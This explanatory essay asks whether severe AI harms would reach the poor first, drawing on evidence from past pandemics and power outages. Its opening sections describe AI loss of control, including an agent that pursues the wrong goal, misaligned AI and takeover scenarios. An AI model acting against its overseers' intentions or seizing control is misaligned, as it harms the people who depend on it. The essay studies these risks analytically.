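# Whether severe AI harms would fall first on the economically marginal

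## What would it mean for AI harms to reach the economically marginal first?

Severe artificial intelligence (AI) harm here means large-scale death, destitution or lasting loss of rights that AI causes or enables, short of the collapse or extinction of humanity. Debate usually concerns how likely a catastrophe is and how large it would be. A separate question is who would bear the harm, and whether it would fall first on the economically marginal, meaning people, places or countries with little income or savings to absorb a loss. The answer may depend on how the harm comes about, and researchers mostly discuss three routes.

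Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, covers fraud, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Because misuse is deliberate, who gets harmed depends partly on what the attacker wants.

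Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. (Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a more extreme case, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control.) It can happen without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but elsewhere the damage depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

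Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces the people they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to stories of misuse and sudden takeover. Many separate decisions to replace people with AI that does the job better would be enough to cause it, even if nobody misused AI and no AI rebelled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this kind and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

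The early phase is the period in which severe AI harms occur but people may still avert a full catastrophe. It might last decades if disempowerment is gradual, or days if a takeover is sudden. A sudden takeover might also have no early phase, in which case it hardly makes sense to ask who would be hurt first.

### First, hardest and longest

"The poor will suffer first" can mean at least three things: that poor people are harmed earlier than others, that they are harmed more severely, or that they suffer for longer. These claims are easy to confuse because they are often true together, though they need not be.

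Suppose criminals use AI to shut down the pumps that supply water to two towns, well-off Westhill and poor Eastmarsh. The table gives three versions of the story, and in each only one of the claims is true.

| Claim that is true | When the taps run dry | Residents who fall ill | When households are back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmarsh is hit first | Eastmarsh on Monday, Westhill on Thursday | 2% in both towns | A month after the taps ran dry, in both towns |
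| Eastmarsh is hit hardest | Monday in both towns | 6% in Eastmarsh, 2% in Westhill | After a month in both towns |
| Eastmarsh suffers longest | Monday in both towns | 2% in both towns | After a year in Eastmarsh, a month in Westhill |

The reasons differ too. Eastmarsh might lose water first because its pumps run on older software. More people might fall ill there because more of them were already in poor health. And the town might take a year to recover because families borrowed money to get through the month and then had to pay it back.

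Damage to health, livelihood and rights is a better guide to who is hit hardest than the amount of money lost. A Westhill family that loses $5,000 of its savings has lost ten times as much as an Eastmarsh family that loses $500, but the Eastmarsh family may have lost its rent money.

The claims can also be true of different groups. Westhill's taps might run dry first, while most of the eventual deaths occur in Eastmarsh. A crossover occurs when the group that is hit harder changes over time. It is easy to miss, because an official who looked only at the first week's patients would think the attack was a Westhill problem.

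### Two meanings of "marginal"

"Economically marginal" can also describe people whose work the economy can do without, a meaning that matters a good deal for AI. This group overlaps with the poor less than one might think. A hospital cleaner may be poor but essential to running the hospital. A translator whose clients no longer need translators may own a house outright and be far from poor.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. People who are marginal only in the sense that they are unneeded are relatively disempowered, but they can become absolutely disempowered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which AI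 displaces people from paid jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. How quickly this happens depends on people's savings, public support and other assets, so even among the unneeded, those who start out poor would probably reach that point sooner.

Who counts as economically marginal also depends on whether people are compared within a country or across countries. Bengio and colleagues think that AI could widen inequality in both cases. Within a country, earnings may shift from workers to the owners of firms that build or use AI. Countries with skilled workforces and good digital infrastructure are likely to gain sooner than others, and one study they cite estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The same person can be marginal in one comparison but not the other. A call-centre worker in the Philippines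 who loses a job to AI may have earned more than most of the neighbours but much less than the customers on the line.

### What decides who is harmed

Whether a given person is hurt, and how badly, depends on four factors.

| Factor | What it is | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard exposure | How likely a harmful event is to reach a person or place | First |
| Susceptibility | How much damage the event does to those it reaches | Hardest |
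| Coping capacity | The savings, insurance, services and alternatives that let people limit a loss and recover from it | Longest, and partly hardest |
| Voice | The ability to get a harm noticed, stopped and compensated | Longest |

In the water story, Eastmarsh's old pumps increase its residents' exposure to the hazard, and their poor health makes them more susceptible to it. Coping capacity includes money for bottled water on Monday, which may prevent illness altogether, and savings, which keep a family from spending the next year in debt. Voice affects how long the harm lasts, because a town that can get a minister on the telephone will probably get its pumps repaired sooner. It also affects which town outsiders think was harmed first, because if nobody records the first cases in Eastmarsh, the first recorded cases will be in Westhill.

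Poverty usually means lower coping capacity and less voice, and often higher susceptibility, but its effect on the fourth factor, hazard exposure, is much less predictable. People with no bank account are safe from an attack that empties bank accounts, at least until the shops they depend on can no longer pay suppliers. Poverty alone therefore does less to establish "first" than the other two claims.

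### Why the first victims might be anyone

A theory in medical sociology turns this observation into a prediction. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin mistakenly declared that lower-class Americans were no more likely to develop disease than anyone else. Better sanitation and mass immunisation had dealt with most of the old causes of the health gap between rich and poor, but new ones replaced them. Differences in smoking, diet and exercise came to separate the two groups, much as dirty water and crowded housing once had.

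In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) tried to explain why the health gap between rich and poor persisted after its earlier causes were gone. They argued that money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections protect people whatever the disease. Someone with these resources can leave a district where cholera is spreading or, in another century, reduce the risk of heart disease by eating well and finding a good cardiologist. Because the same resources help against different dangers, closing off one path from poverty to illness does not stop others from opening. They therefore called a lack of resources a "fundamental cause" of disease, because its effect remains even after the cause nearest to the illness is dealt with.

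Resources help only if people know what to do with them. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) describes the clearest case, a disease that nobody yet knows how to prevent or cure. At first, rich and poor run the same risk because money can't buy protection. Once somebody discovers what causes the disease or what stops it, people with more resources learn of the discovery and are better able to act on it, so their risk falls faster than other people's. The victims are then increasingly poor, though the disease itself has not changed. The gap may close again if protection reaches everyone. Polio struck people of all classes, including President Franklin Roosevelt, until there was a vaccine. The well-off were then more likely to be vaccinated, but only for a short time, because the United States soon distributed the vaccine widely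 and the disease all but vanished there.

Smoking shows the middle of the sequence unfolding over decades. Polls from 1954, when the evidence on lung cancer was just coming out, show no difference by education in who believed it, and no strong link between education and smoking. Over the next 45 years, sharp differences by education emerged in both. Phelan and colleagues also report that the mortality gap between classes is wider for causes of death that doctors know how to prevent, such as lung cancer, than for those they mostly do not, such as brain cancer. That is hard to explain unless the use of resources plays a large part.

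Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, tested the theory in a setting where resources make little difference. They compared monks who had university degrees, and mostly held leading positions, with monks who had no higher education and worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. All of them had the same housing, similar food and equal access to medical care. Among 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in survival in any generation. This is what the theory predicts, though monks are an unusual population and the study could have missed a small difference. Schmitz and colleagues also note that class differences in mortality are not necessarily larger in countries with more economic inequality, which fits the theory less well.

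The first victims of a hazard can come from any class, depending on whose way of life happens to expose them to it. Sometimes they are the rich. Before doctors knew that cholesterol was dangerous, levels were probably higher among the well-off, who could afford more fatty food. *Waves of inequality*, a study of intensive care in Sweden, mentions skin cancer as a case with competing patterns, because richer northern Europeans are more likely to travel abroad and poorer ones are more likely to work outdoors. Khlat and Le Coeur (2021), in *COVID-19 Epidemic*, use the theory to explain why the disease moved from the upper classes to the working class within months.

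Extending the theory from disease to AI is an inference, and the theory fits best where the danger is new. If an AI system finds a way into computers that no security team has seen before, an expensive security team may help little on the first day and a great deal a month later. But many AI harms would be familiar ones that AI makes cheaper to commit. Banks and insurers have long experience of fraud, so customers with good banks and good insurance would have an advantage from the start. Savings also help people recover from a loss even when nobody understands what caused it. So even if anyone may be a victim at the beginning, as the theory predicts, poor victims could still be hurt worse than rich ones and recover more slowly.

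AI also changes fast, and Link and Phelan's theory depends on change. If no new risks or remedies ever appeared, the gap would shrink as people dealt with the old ones. A steady supply of new AI capabilities could keep restarting the sequence, each time with a fairly mixed group of first victims and a growing share of poor ones afterwards.

### Does AI takeover threaten everyone alike?

Some effective altruists reject the question. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members rank AI takeover among the world's most pressing problems. In online debates, some argue that takeover has no special connection with poverty, because extinction or the collapse of civilisation would affect everyone. They compare it to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would be of little help, and say that nobody has described a misaligned AI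 (one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions) that would hurt only the poor. The argument extends to work, since AI that could do every task as well as a person would put programmers out of work as well as coal miners.

Others in the same debates reply that existing AI harms, such as those from discriminatory algorithms in criminal sentencing, fall mostly on disadvantaged people, and that transformative technologies have generally been harder on people of lower social status. They see no reason why more powerful AI should break the pattern, although they grant that it might not hold for extinction itself. The usual answer is that the same could be said of pandemics or climate change, so the pattern is not specific to AI. That seems right, but the pattern could still be real.

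Singh and Vale wrote *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* as a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They argue that southern populations are more vulnerable to existential risk, and that discussions of this risk usually focus too much on single catastrophic events such as an asteroid or a superintelligence. In their view, whether a hazard threatens a society's existence also depends on how exposed and how vulnerable that society is. They give three examples. Rich countries develop autonomous weapons that armies then use in poorer ones, and they cite a United Nations panel's finding that such weapons attacked retreating forces in Libya. Automation may end the offshoring of work to countries with weak safety nets, and they quote a press report that the use of bots in call centres had risen from under 10% before the COVID-19 pandemic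 to almost 25%. Mining for AI hardware and the electronic waste from that hardware do the most damage where environmental agencies lack money.

Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. Libya is direct evidence that a hazard reached a poorer country early. In the call-centre case, the essay shows that bots were spreading, but its claim that workers will be left without a livelihood is a prediction. Some of the disagreement is also about the word "existential", which Singh and Vale use for threats to the survival of particular populations and the other side uses for threats to the survival or future of humanity as a whole.

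The theory of fundamental causes offers a good argument that AI would endanger rich and poor equally, though people who hold that view don't usually use this argument. A takeover that nobody knew how to resist would be like brain cancer, a cause of death against which money buys little protection. But the argument covers only the takeover itself. Even if a completed takeover would spare nobody, the poor could still be hurt sooner or worse in the months or years before it. To deny this, one would have to show either that there would be no significant early phase or that money would buy no protection during it.

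## Who fell ill first, and who died most, in past pandemics?

A new disease reaches people before anyone knows how to stop it, so past pandemics give some idea of who suffers in the first weeks of an unfamiliar danger and who suffers later. Social historians writing between 1970 and 1990 tended to think that the 1918 influenza pandemic had affected all classes alike. Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg recount in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (2021) that part of the evidence was anecdotal, such as the illness of the king of Spain and the death of Prince Erik of Sweden at 29. Later work with better records found that class mattered a good deal, though not always in the expected direction.

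### Bergen, 1918–19

Most surveys of the time covered only the autumn wave of 1918 or combined all the waves. In Bergen, Norway, however, trained nurses visited households in eight randomly chosen boroughs and asked who had had an influenza-like illness and when. *1918 pandemic morbidity* (Mamelund, 2018) reanalyzes the published totals, which cover 10,633 people, or about 12% of the population. It uses the number of rooms in a flat as a measure of wealth, because in Oslo at the time this number rose with rent and household income.

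The table gives the share of people who reported an illness. The autumn and winter columns exclude most people who had already been ill.

| Size of flat | Summer 1918 | Autumn 1918 | Winter 1919 | All three waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 27% | 15% | 11% | 45% |
| Two rooms | 31% | 18% | 7% | 48% |
| Three rooms | 20% | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| Four or more rooms | 20% | 20% | 10% | 43% |

In summer, people in one- and two-room flats were clearly more likely to fall ill than people in larger ones. By autumn they were less likely to, and in winter there was no clear pattern. Over the whole pandemic, their illness rate was still about four percentage points higher.

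Work and holidays probably explain much of the summer gap. Transport, hotel and industrial workers were among the Norwegians who fell ill that summer, while families who could afford a holiday were often out of town when the virus came through. Those families would then have had no immunity when the autumn wave came. School records from Oslo fit this account, since more children from the rich west side than from the poor east side missed school with influenza that autumn.

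The summer finding is solid, but the autumn one is much weaker. The autumn difference between the smallest and largest flats is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, so it could well be chance. Immunity is also an incomplete explanation, because the autumn figures already leave out most people who had reported an illness in summer. It works only if many others in small flats had caught the virus without noticing, or if they were safer because so many of their neighbours were immune. In nine American cities that autumn, poorer people fell ill more often than richer ones, possibly because some of those cities had had no summer wave.

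The individual records from Bergen are lost, so Mamelund could not adjust for age or distinguish a well-off bachelor living in one room from a large family sharing one. The sample also had only 72 deaths, too few to compare death rates between rich and poor.

### Deaths in 1918

Other records do show a difference in deaths. The review *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* describes a Norwegian study in which the death rate was 49% higher in the most deprived class than in the most advantaged. It also reports that American cities with the highest share of illiterate residents had 21 more deaths per 10,000 people than cities with the lowest share.

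Mamelund and colleagues combined 46 estimates from 35 studies of the 1918 and 2009 influenza pandemics. The odds of a bad outcome (infection, a hospital stay or death, depending on the study) were about 1.4 times as high for people of the lowest socioeconomic status as for those of the highest. This average is rough because the studies differed widely in what they counted. The few studies that compared patients who died or needed intensive care with other hospital patients found no significant link with status, although the team had expected the gap to widen as outcomes became more severe. Much of the disadvantage may therefore have arisen before people reached a hospital.

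Income could also matter less than conditions that often go with it, such as air pollution. Richard Franke, writing for a London School of Economics blog, compared parishes in the German kingdom of Württemberg. Death rates rose by about one per 1,000 more in low-income parishes than in middle- and high-income ones. But his model implies that the roughly 39,000 deaths in 1918 would have fallen by 400 if every community had been in the richest third, and by 1,600 if every community had been in the third with the least air pollution.

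These gaps are small compared with those between countries. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used death registers from 1918–20 to estimate deaths above the normal number. At the extremes, Wisconsin lost 0.25% of its population and India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8%, about 31 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Study* (2006), a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Differences in income per head accounted for about half of the variation in mortality. Places with 10% higher income per head had, on average, 9% to 10% lower mortality.

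Murray and colleagues then estimated that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in 2004, with a range of 51 to 81 million, and that 96% of the deaths would have been in the developing world. They projected about 297,000 deaths in the United States, compared with the government's estimate of 1.9 million for a pandemic like that of 1918.

The projection depends heavily on the link between income and mortality. Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, considered a version of the same method but chose another, partly because the first assumes an exponential relationship that yields very high death rates for the poorest countries. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson worried instead that the projection was too optimistic about rich countries, where it implied a third of the mortality of 1918.

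Old registers can also mislead. Japan's imply that influenza killed less than 1% of the population, an unusually low share. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts instead and put the loss at 3.6% to 3.7%, close to other parts of Asia. Errors of this size make the 96% doubtful as a precise figure, but they do not eliminate the gap between Wisconsin and central India.

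### COVID-19 started among the better-off

Germany's early COVID-19 cases came disproportionately from prosperous districts. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wachtler, Michalski et al., 2020) matched 186,839 confirmed cases to a deprivation index for the country's 401 districts. Up to mid-June 2020, the least deprived fifth of districts had 2.4 times as many cases per head among women as the most deprived fifth, and 2.7 times as many among men.

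Most of that difference built up before mid-April, and by mid-May the national gap in new cases had closed. In Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, the southern states with the worst outbreaks, the pattern reversed from mid-April, and the more deprived districts had higher rates.

Skiing trips to the Alps seem to have brought much of the virus into Germany, and the south is the richest part of the country and the nearest to the Alps. Some of the early gap may therefore reflect geography as much as wealth. District averages also can't show whether the people who fell ill were themselves well off.

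In *When lockdown policies amplify social inequalities in COVID-19 infections*, Bajos, Jusot and colleagues (2021) asked 10,101 adults in France's three worst-affected regions about their symptoms in April and early May 2020, and estimated whether each probable infection had occurred before or during lockdown. Among senior managers and others in the upper class, the share with a probable infection fell from 8.8% before lockdown to 4.3% during it, while in the working class it fell only from 6.9% to 5.5%.

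Class made almost no difference over the two periods combined, so the change shows up only when they are compared. The evidence for it is borderline, however. After adjustment for housing, work and other factors, the odds of having caught the disease during lockdown rather than before it were 1.57 times as high for working-class patients as for upper-class patients (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.48). The survey also relied on self-reported symptoms, which may have had causes other than COVID-19.

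The Swedish study *Waves of inequality* has firmer data because it linked each adult's family income to national records of intensive care. In the first wave, the poorest quarter of adults had 1.27 times the richest quarter's risk of needing intensive care. The ratio rose to 1.55 in the second wave and 3.72 in the third. Although the ratio was highest in the third wave, the greatest number of extra cases among poorer people came in the second, because far fewer people needed intensive care in the third.

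During COVID-19, the shift from rich to poor was common but not the rule. Beese, Waldhauer and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Dynamics of Socioeconomic Inequalities in COVID-19 Outcomes*, reviewed 46 studies containing 93 separate analyses. In 39 analyses (41.9%), better-off people or places had the higher rates at first and worse-off ones had them later. Another nine found some other crossover, and a few places switched back and forth several times. But 44 found a gap that persisted or grew, mostly to the disadvantage of the poor.

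All 46 studies come from high-income countries, and 42 of them measured wealth only by area. However, Beese and colleagues found two studies from Brazil, outside the scope of their review, that described the same shift from richer to poorer populations.

The pattern was less clear in Ireland. *COVID-19 incidence and outcome by affluence/deprivation across three pandemic waves in Ireland* (McKeown, McCourt and colleagues, 2023) found no overall link between deprivation and infection in the first wave. In most age groups, people in deprived areas were more likely to catch the disease, but those aged 20 to 39 were less likely to. Once diagnosed, people in deprived areas were more likely to be admitted to hospital, but not more likely to need intensive care or, overall, to die.

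### How money came to protect people

The changes make more sense if one follows the virus from its arrival to the hospital ward.

In 2020, business travellers, skiers and, in Hong Kong, students returning from abroad often brought Covid-19 into new places. Wealthier people were more exposed at this stage because they could afford to travel. But travellers are not always the main early victims. In Bergen, the first wave seems to have missed many holidaymakers and infected hotel and transport workers.

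After that, the virus spreads locally, and crowding begins to matter because poorer families have less space to isolate a sick person. In Bergen, they probably also had fewer bathrooms, which would have made it harder to follow official advice to wash their hands.

Then people try to avoid each other, and how well they can do so depends on their jobs. In early 2021 about 66% of Swedish managers and highly educated employees worked from home, compared with about 6% of workers in service, care and sales. In the French survey, probable infections fell from 8.1% before lockdown to 4.7% during it among people who worked from home full time, but rose slightly, from 6.6% to 7.1%, among those who still went out to work. In Germany, clusters appeared from late April in meat plants, among migrant farm workers and in refugee housing.

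Lockdown probably sped up this change more than it caused it. Khlat and Le Coeur point out that the better-off would have used the new knowledge about the virus anyway, by arranging to work at home. They compare COVID-19 with HIV, where richer people also took up prevention sooner once doctors knew how the virus spread, but the shift took years instead of months.

Poorer people more often have chronic conditions that make COVID-19 dangerous. They may also be more likely to fall ill after encountering a virus. When researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to cold and influenza viruses, people of lower status developed symptoms more often.

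Access to care, including vaccines once they exist, comes last. By Sweden's third wave every adult could get a vaccine, yet take-up still differed by income. Adjusting for vaccination reduced the poorest quarter's relative risk of intensive care from 3.72 to 2.39. The researchers suspect that poorer health accounts for most of the remaining excess risk, since by then Sweden had almost fully reopened and people of all incomes were being exposed to the virus. These findings roughly fit the theory of fundamental causes, and they show that making a vaccine free does not by itself remove the gap.

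### Which countries lost most to COVID-19?

The global pattern of COVID-19 deaths looks quite unlike Murray's projection. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, nearly three times the number that countries had reported as COVID-19 deaths. Middle-income countries had 81% of the excess deaths, high-income countries 15% and low-income countries 4%, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022). High-income countries have about 16% of the world's people and low-income countries about 9%, so the richest countries had roughly their share of the deaths and the poorest had less than theirs.

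Middle-income countries had the highest excess death rates during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled results for 79 countries, found about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income ones. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* found the highest rates in central Europe, eastern Europe and central Asia, taken together, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean.

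Age explains a good part of this. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and poor countries have few of them. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, estimated from age, sex and existing illness that the virus would kill 0.11% of those infected in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific. They treated the figures for poorer regions as minimums, because the calculation started from death rates in countries with advanced hospitals. Poor countries had no such advantage in the 1918 influenza, which killed mainly young adults.

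The toll in the poorest countries is also the least certain. Only 6 of the 47 countries in WHO's Africa region had national monthly death figures for the pandemic, and for most of the others statisticians had to predict deaths from other information. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) now puts the global toll for 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. It also estimates that WHO received information about the cause of only about a third of the world's deaths in 2023.

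Global excess deaths rose from 4.5 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2021, the year when vaccines became widely available in rich countries. Much of the increase came from one wave in India in mid-2021, when only a few per cent of Indians had received two vaccine doses. By the end of that year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. *Income inequality and pandemics* likewise describes less wealthy countries as left behind in vaccination.

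In *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries*, Oshitani, Kamigaki and Suzuki (2008) warned that rich countries made most of the world's influenza vaccine and would probably get most of the first doses in a pandemic. They also calculated that if 35% of people caught pandemic influenza, patients would need about 21% of hospital beds in high-income countries and 79% in low-income ones. Bangladesh and Nepal would have too few beds even if only 15% fell ill.

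The World Bank estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic had also pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020, the largest one-year rise since its global records began in 1990. It found that the poorest 40% of the world's people lost about 4% of their income that year, twice the percentage lost by the richest fifth. A young population may have protected poor countries from some of the deaths, but it did little to protect the incomes of people such as street traders, who lost their customers.

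### Did the Black Death make people more equal?

The argument that great plagues reduce inequality is an old one. *The Great Leveler* (2017), by the historian Walter Scheidel, is a prominent modern version that counts plague among the few forces that have reduced inequality on a large scale. His main example is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps more, from 1347 to 1351.

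In England, the Black Death killed about a quarter of the great landholders, more than 40% of parish priests and, on many manors, around half of the peasant tenants. The records are patchy and cover different kinds of people, but this ranking is plausible, since a lord could retreat to another manor and a priest had to visit the dying. Skeletons from a London plague cemetery suggest that people who were already frail were also more likely to die, though frailty mattered less than it did in ordinary times.

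The survivors gained, but slowly. Labour was scarce and the amount of land had not changed, so workers could ask for higher wages. King Edward III and his council tried to stop them in 1349 with an ordinance that capped wages at their pre-plague level, and Parliament followed with a statute in 1351. Prices also rose, and real wages in England improved little until the late 1370s. By the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's pay bought about twice as much as before the plague, so most of the benefit went to the survivors' children and grandchildren.

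Plagues did not always reduce inequality. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to the shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. The plague of 1630 killed about a third of the people of northern Italy, but inequality there hardly fell.

The levelling argument is partly right, but it concerns survivors' wages, and it can hold even if the poor died in greater numbers. It also depends on an enormous death toll. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 1% to 2% of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed about 0.3%, far too few to make labour scarce in the same way. Medieval landlords also had no substitute for workers. If AI could replace the workers who died, employers would have less reason to raise survivors' wages.

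### If someone released a pathogen on purpose

A deliberately released virus that passed from person to person, whether or not AI had helped to make it, would still spread fastest through crowded homes and among people who cannot work from home. It would do more damage to people in poor health. As in earlier pandemics, the burden would probably move towards poorer people and poorer countries as others gained protection.

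A pandemic started deliberately might begin very differently, because an attacker can choose the place. An attack on an airport or a government district would expose many well-off people early. But even an attack on the powerful can kill others first. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American senators and journalists. Five people died, none of them senators. Two were postal workers from the Washington sorting office that had handled the Senate's mail. Officials tested and treated Senate staff within days, but the sorting office stayed open for almost a week after a Senate aide opened one of the letters. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so this is only a small-scale comparison.

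Travellers took weeks to spread COVID-19 around the world. An attacker who released a virus in several cities at once could skip that stage, so the period in which the better-off run the greater risk might be very short or never happen. But if the disease spread faster than people could learn how to avoid it, the better-off would also have less time to use their wealth to protect themselves.

The advantage of being rich would depend largely on whether a remedy already existed. Rich countries would have an advantage from the first day of an outbreak of a known agent such as smallpox. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Few poor countries could afford to prepare on that scale. Oshitani and colleagues calculated that buying enough of the influenza drug oseltamivir for a quarter of the population would cost 0.11% of a year's health spending in high-income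 countries and 12.9% in low-income ones. If an engineered virus escaped existing vaccines, the rich could at first buy little protection except distance from other people. Their larger advantage would return when somebody developed a vaccine and began to decide who got it first.

A virus much deadlier than COVID-19 could prove even this expectation wrong. When Murray's projection appeared, Michael Osterholm, who directed the Minnesota centre, objected that a pandemic severe enough to stop factories and ships would do acute damage in rich countries. Their hospitals had almost no spare capacity, their businesses relied on just-in-time supplies, and other countries made about 80% of their medicines. He thought people in poorer countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them knew how to grow food.

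## Who goes without when power, hospitals and payment systems fail?

Osterholm's worry that rich countries depend on systems with little to spare applies not only to medicine and food but also to electricity, hospital computers and card payments. AI could disrupt any of these if someone used it in an attack or if it malfunctioned. So far, storms, ordinary criminals and faulty software updates have caused nearly all the failures that researchers have studied. Those failures are still useful comparisons, since a family in a cold, dark flat has much the same problem whatever cut off the power.

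### Waiting for the power to come back

After a hurricane, poorer counties in the southeastern United States tend to wait longer for electricity than richer ones where a similar number of customers lost it. In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) studied eight hurricanes that made landfall between January 2017 and October 2020 and cut power to more than 15 million households and businesses in 588 counties. They timed each county's outage from its peak until fewer than 5% of customers were without power. They ranked counties on a federal index that combines poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance, and adjusted for wind speed, flood risk, population, area and the number of customers who lost power.

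Outages lasted 6.1% longer, or about 170 extra minutes on average, for every ten-percentile-point increase in a county's disadvantage. By this estimate, a county at the 80th percentile of disadvantage would wait about a third longer for power to return than one at the 30th.

The pattern is clearer across the region than in any single storm. Worse-off counties waited longer in seven of the eight hurricanes, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two, Michael and Sally. County figures also don't show differences between neighbourhoods.

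Poor households can wait longer for power even when nobody discriminates against them. American utilities generally restore critical sites first, then commercial and industrial customers, and then as many households as they can as quickly as possible. Suppose a crew has to repair two lines, and each repair takes four hours. One line serves 900 homes in a town and the other serves 60 mobile homes down a country road. If the crew starts in the town, the 960 households spend a total of 4,080 hours without power. If it starts with the mobile homes, the total is 7,440. Starting in the town is the sensible choice, but it means the people in the mobile homes wait eight hours, twice as long as those in the town.

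Ganz and colleagues suggest this rule as a cause but did not test it. Because they adjusted for each county's population and area, any effect of the rule would have to come from finer differences, such as how far poor neighbourhoods are from the commercial districts that crews reconnect early. Years of low investment in poor areas' power lines could have the same effect.

The gap seen after American hurricanes also appears in China. *Unequal power outages induced by natural disasters* finds that, from 2019 to 2021, disasters there lengthened outages by 8.96% in counties the government classes as poor and by 5.34% in other counties. They also made outages more frequent, by 5.19% in poor counties and 3.80% in others.

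*Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to measure how far night-time light dimmed after 30 hurricanes between 2012 and 2024. Allowing for race and housing, neighbourhoods of low socioeconomic status were slightly less likely than others to lose power. Neighbourhoods with many minority residents were considerably more likely to lose it. Neighbourhoods with many mobile homes, crowded housing and few cars lost power more often and recovered more slowly. Such housing often goes with poverty, so the study does not flatly contradict the county results, but it suggests that income alone is a poor guide to who will lose power. Satellites also pick up light from streetlights and shops, and can't show whether a particular home has electricity.

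Lim and colleagues had to leave out Puerto Rico, where the outages were especially severe. After Hurricane Maria in September 2017, some homes waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected had died by the end of February 2018. The lack of electricity was only one of several causes. The risk of death was highest in the poorest municipalities, where it was still elevated when the study period ended.

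### Texas, February 2021

The 2021 Texas blackout is the best-known case in which income seems to have made little difference to who lost power. A winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Flores, McBrien and colleagues (2022) report in *The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* that about 4 million customers, 31% of the total, had no power at the worst point. They found no socioeconomic gap in outages between counties.

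Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images to study outages in areas that typically had fewer than 2,000 residents. When the areas were divided into five income groups, 22% to 24% of people in each group had lost power. After adjusting for race, location and other factors, the study found that richer areas were somewhat more likely to lose power. E&E News, in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, used records from Austin's utility and reported that 62% to 77% of customers lost power in two historically poor postcodes in East Austin, compared with 8% downtown. But in some wealthy suburbs 89% or more did, and across the city there was no statistically significant link between income and outages.

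One study, *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, reaches a different conclusion. It infers outages in Harris County, which includes Houston, from changes in people's activity, and finds that low-income and minority residents had more outages and waited longer for power to return. This is weaker evidence than a utility's own records, because activity can also fall when people leave home or avoid icy roads.

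Income may have mattered so little because of how utilities chose whom to disconnect. Texas law requires them to spare areas with hospitals, fire stations, water plants and other critical facilities, and Shah et al. found that having one nearby reduced the odds of an outage by about 16%. Like the rule for repairs after hurricanes, this rule takes no account of income, but whether such a rule favours the rich depends on where people live.

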